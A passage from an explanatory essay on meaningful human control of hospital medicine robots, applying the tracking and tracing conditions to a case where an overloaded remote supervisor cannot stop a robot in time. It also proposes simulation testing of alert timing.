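- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands their own responsibility for its effects.

A medicine robot on its own fails the tracking condition at the day room because nothing in its software corresponds to a family's need for privacy. If the nurse can redirect it, the two together can meet the condition. With the remote supervisor, tracking failed even though the button worked, because the patient's safety was an obvious reason to stop but could not affect the robot in time.

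Tracing focuses on what people knew. If nobody had told the supervisor that the sensors could miss a person on the floor, he could hardly have understood the risk. An engineer who had seen the sensors fail this way in testing did understand it, and so did a manager who read the test results and still assigned 20 robots to each supervisor. An inquiry should examine the engineer's and manager's decisions before how fast the supervisor pressed a button.

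The tracking and tracing conditions don't settle every case. Liu and Xu point out that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that people disagree about how to apply it. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count when a brother and sister want different things from the robot. A company might satisfy tracing by naming one well-informed engineer, which would help assign responsibility but would not ensure that anyone could stop the next robot in time.

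Liu and Xu suggest that responsibility becomes clearer if people can prove that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage. That could be hard on the supervisor, because his employer or the manufacturer holds the records he would need. The time of the alert, the robot's distance from the patient and the number of other alerts on his screen would all support his case if someone had logged them.

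A US Federal Aviation Administration requirement, also in Mavridou and colleagues' collection, is that early warnings of a failure should allow for the time the user needs to adjust. The hospital can measure that time before it puts the robots to use by giving ten supervisors 20 simulated robots each and staging the same sensor failure. If eight of them stop the robot too late, the hospital should slow the robots down, issue the alert earlier or give each supervisor fewer robots. If the hospital changes nothing, the test results will be evidence that it knew a supervisor was unlikely to stop the robot in time.
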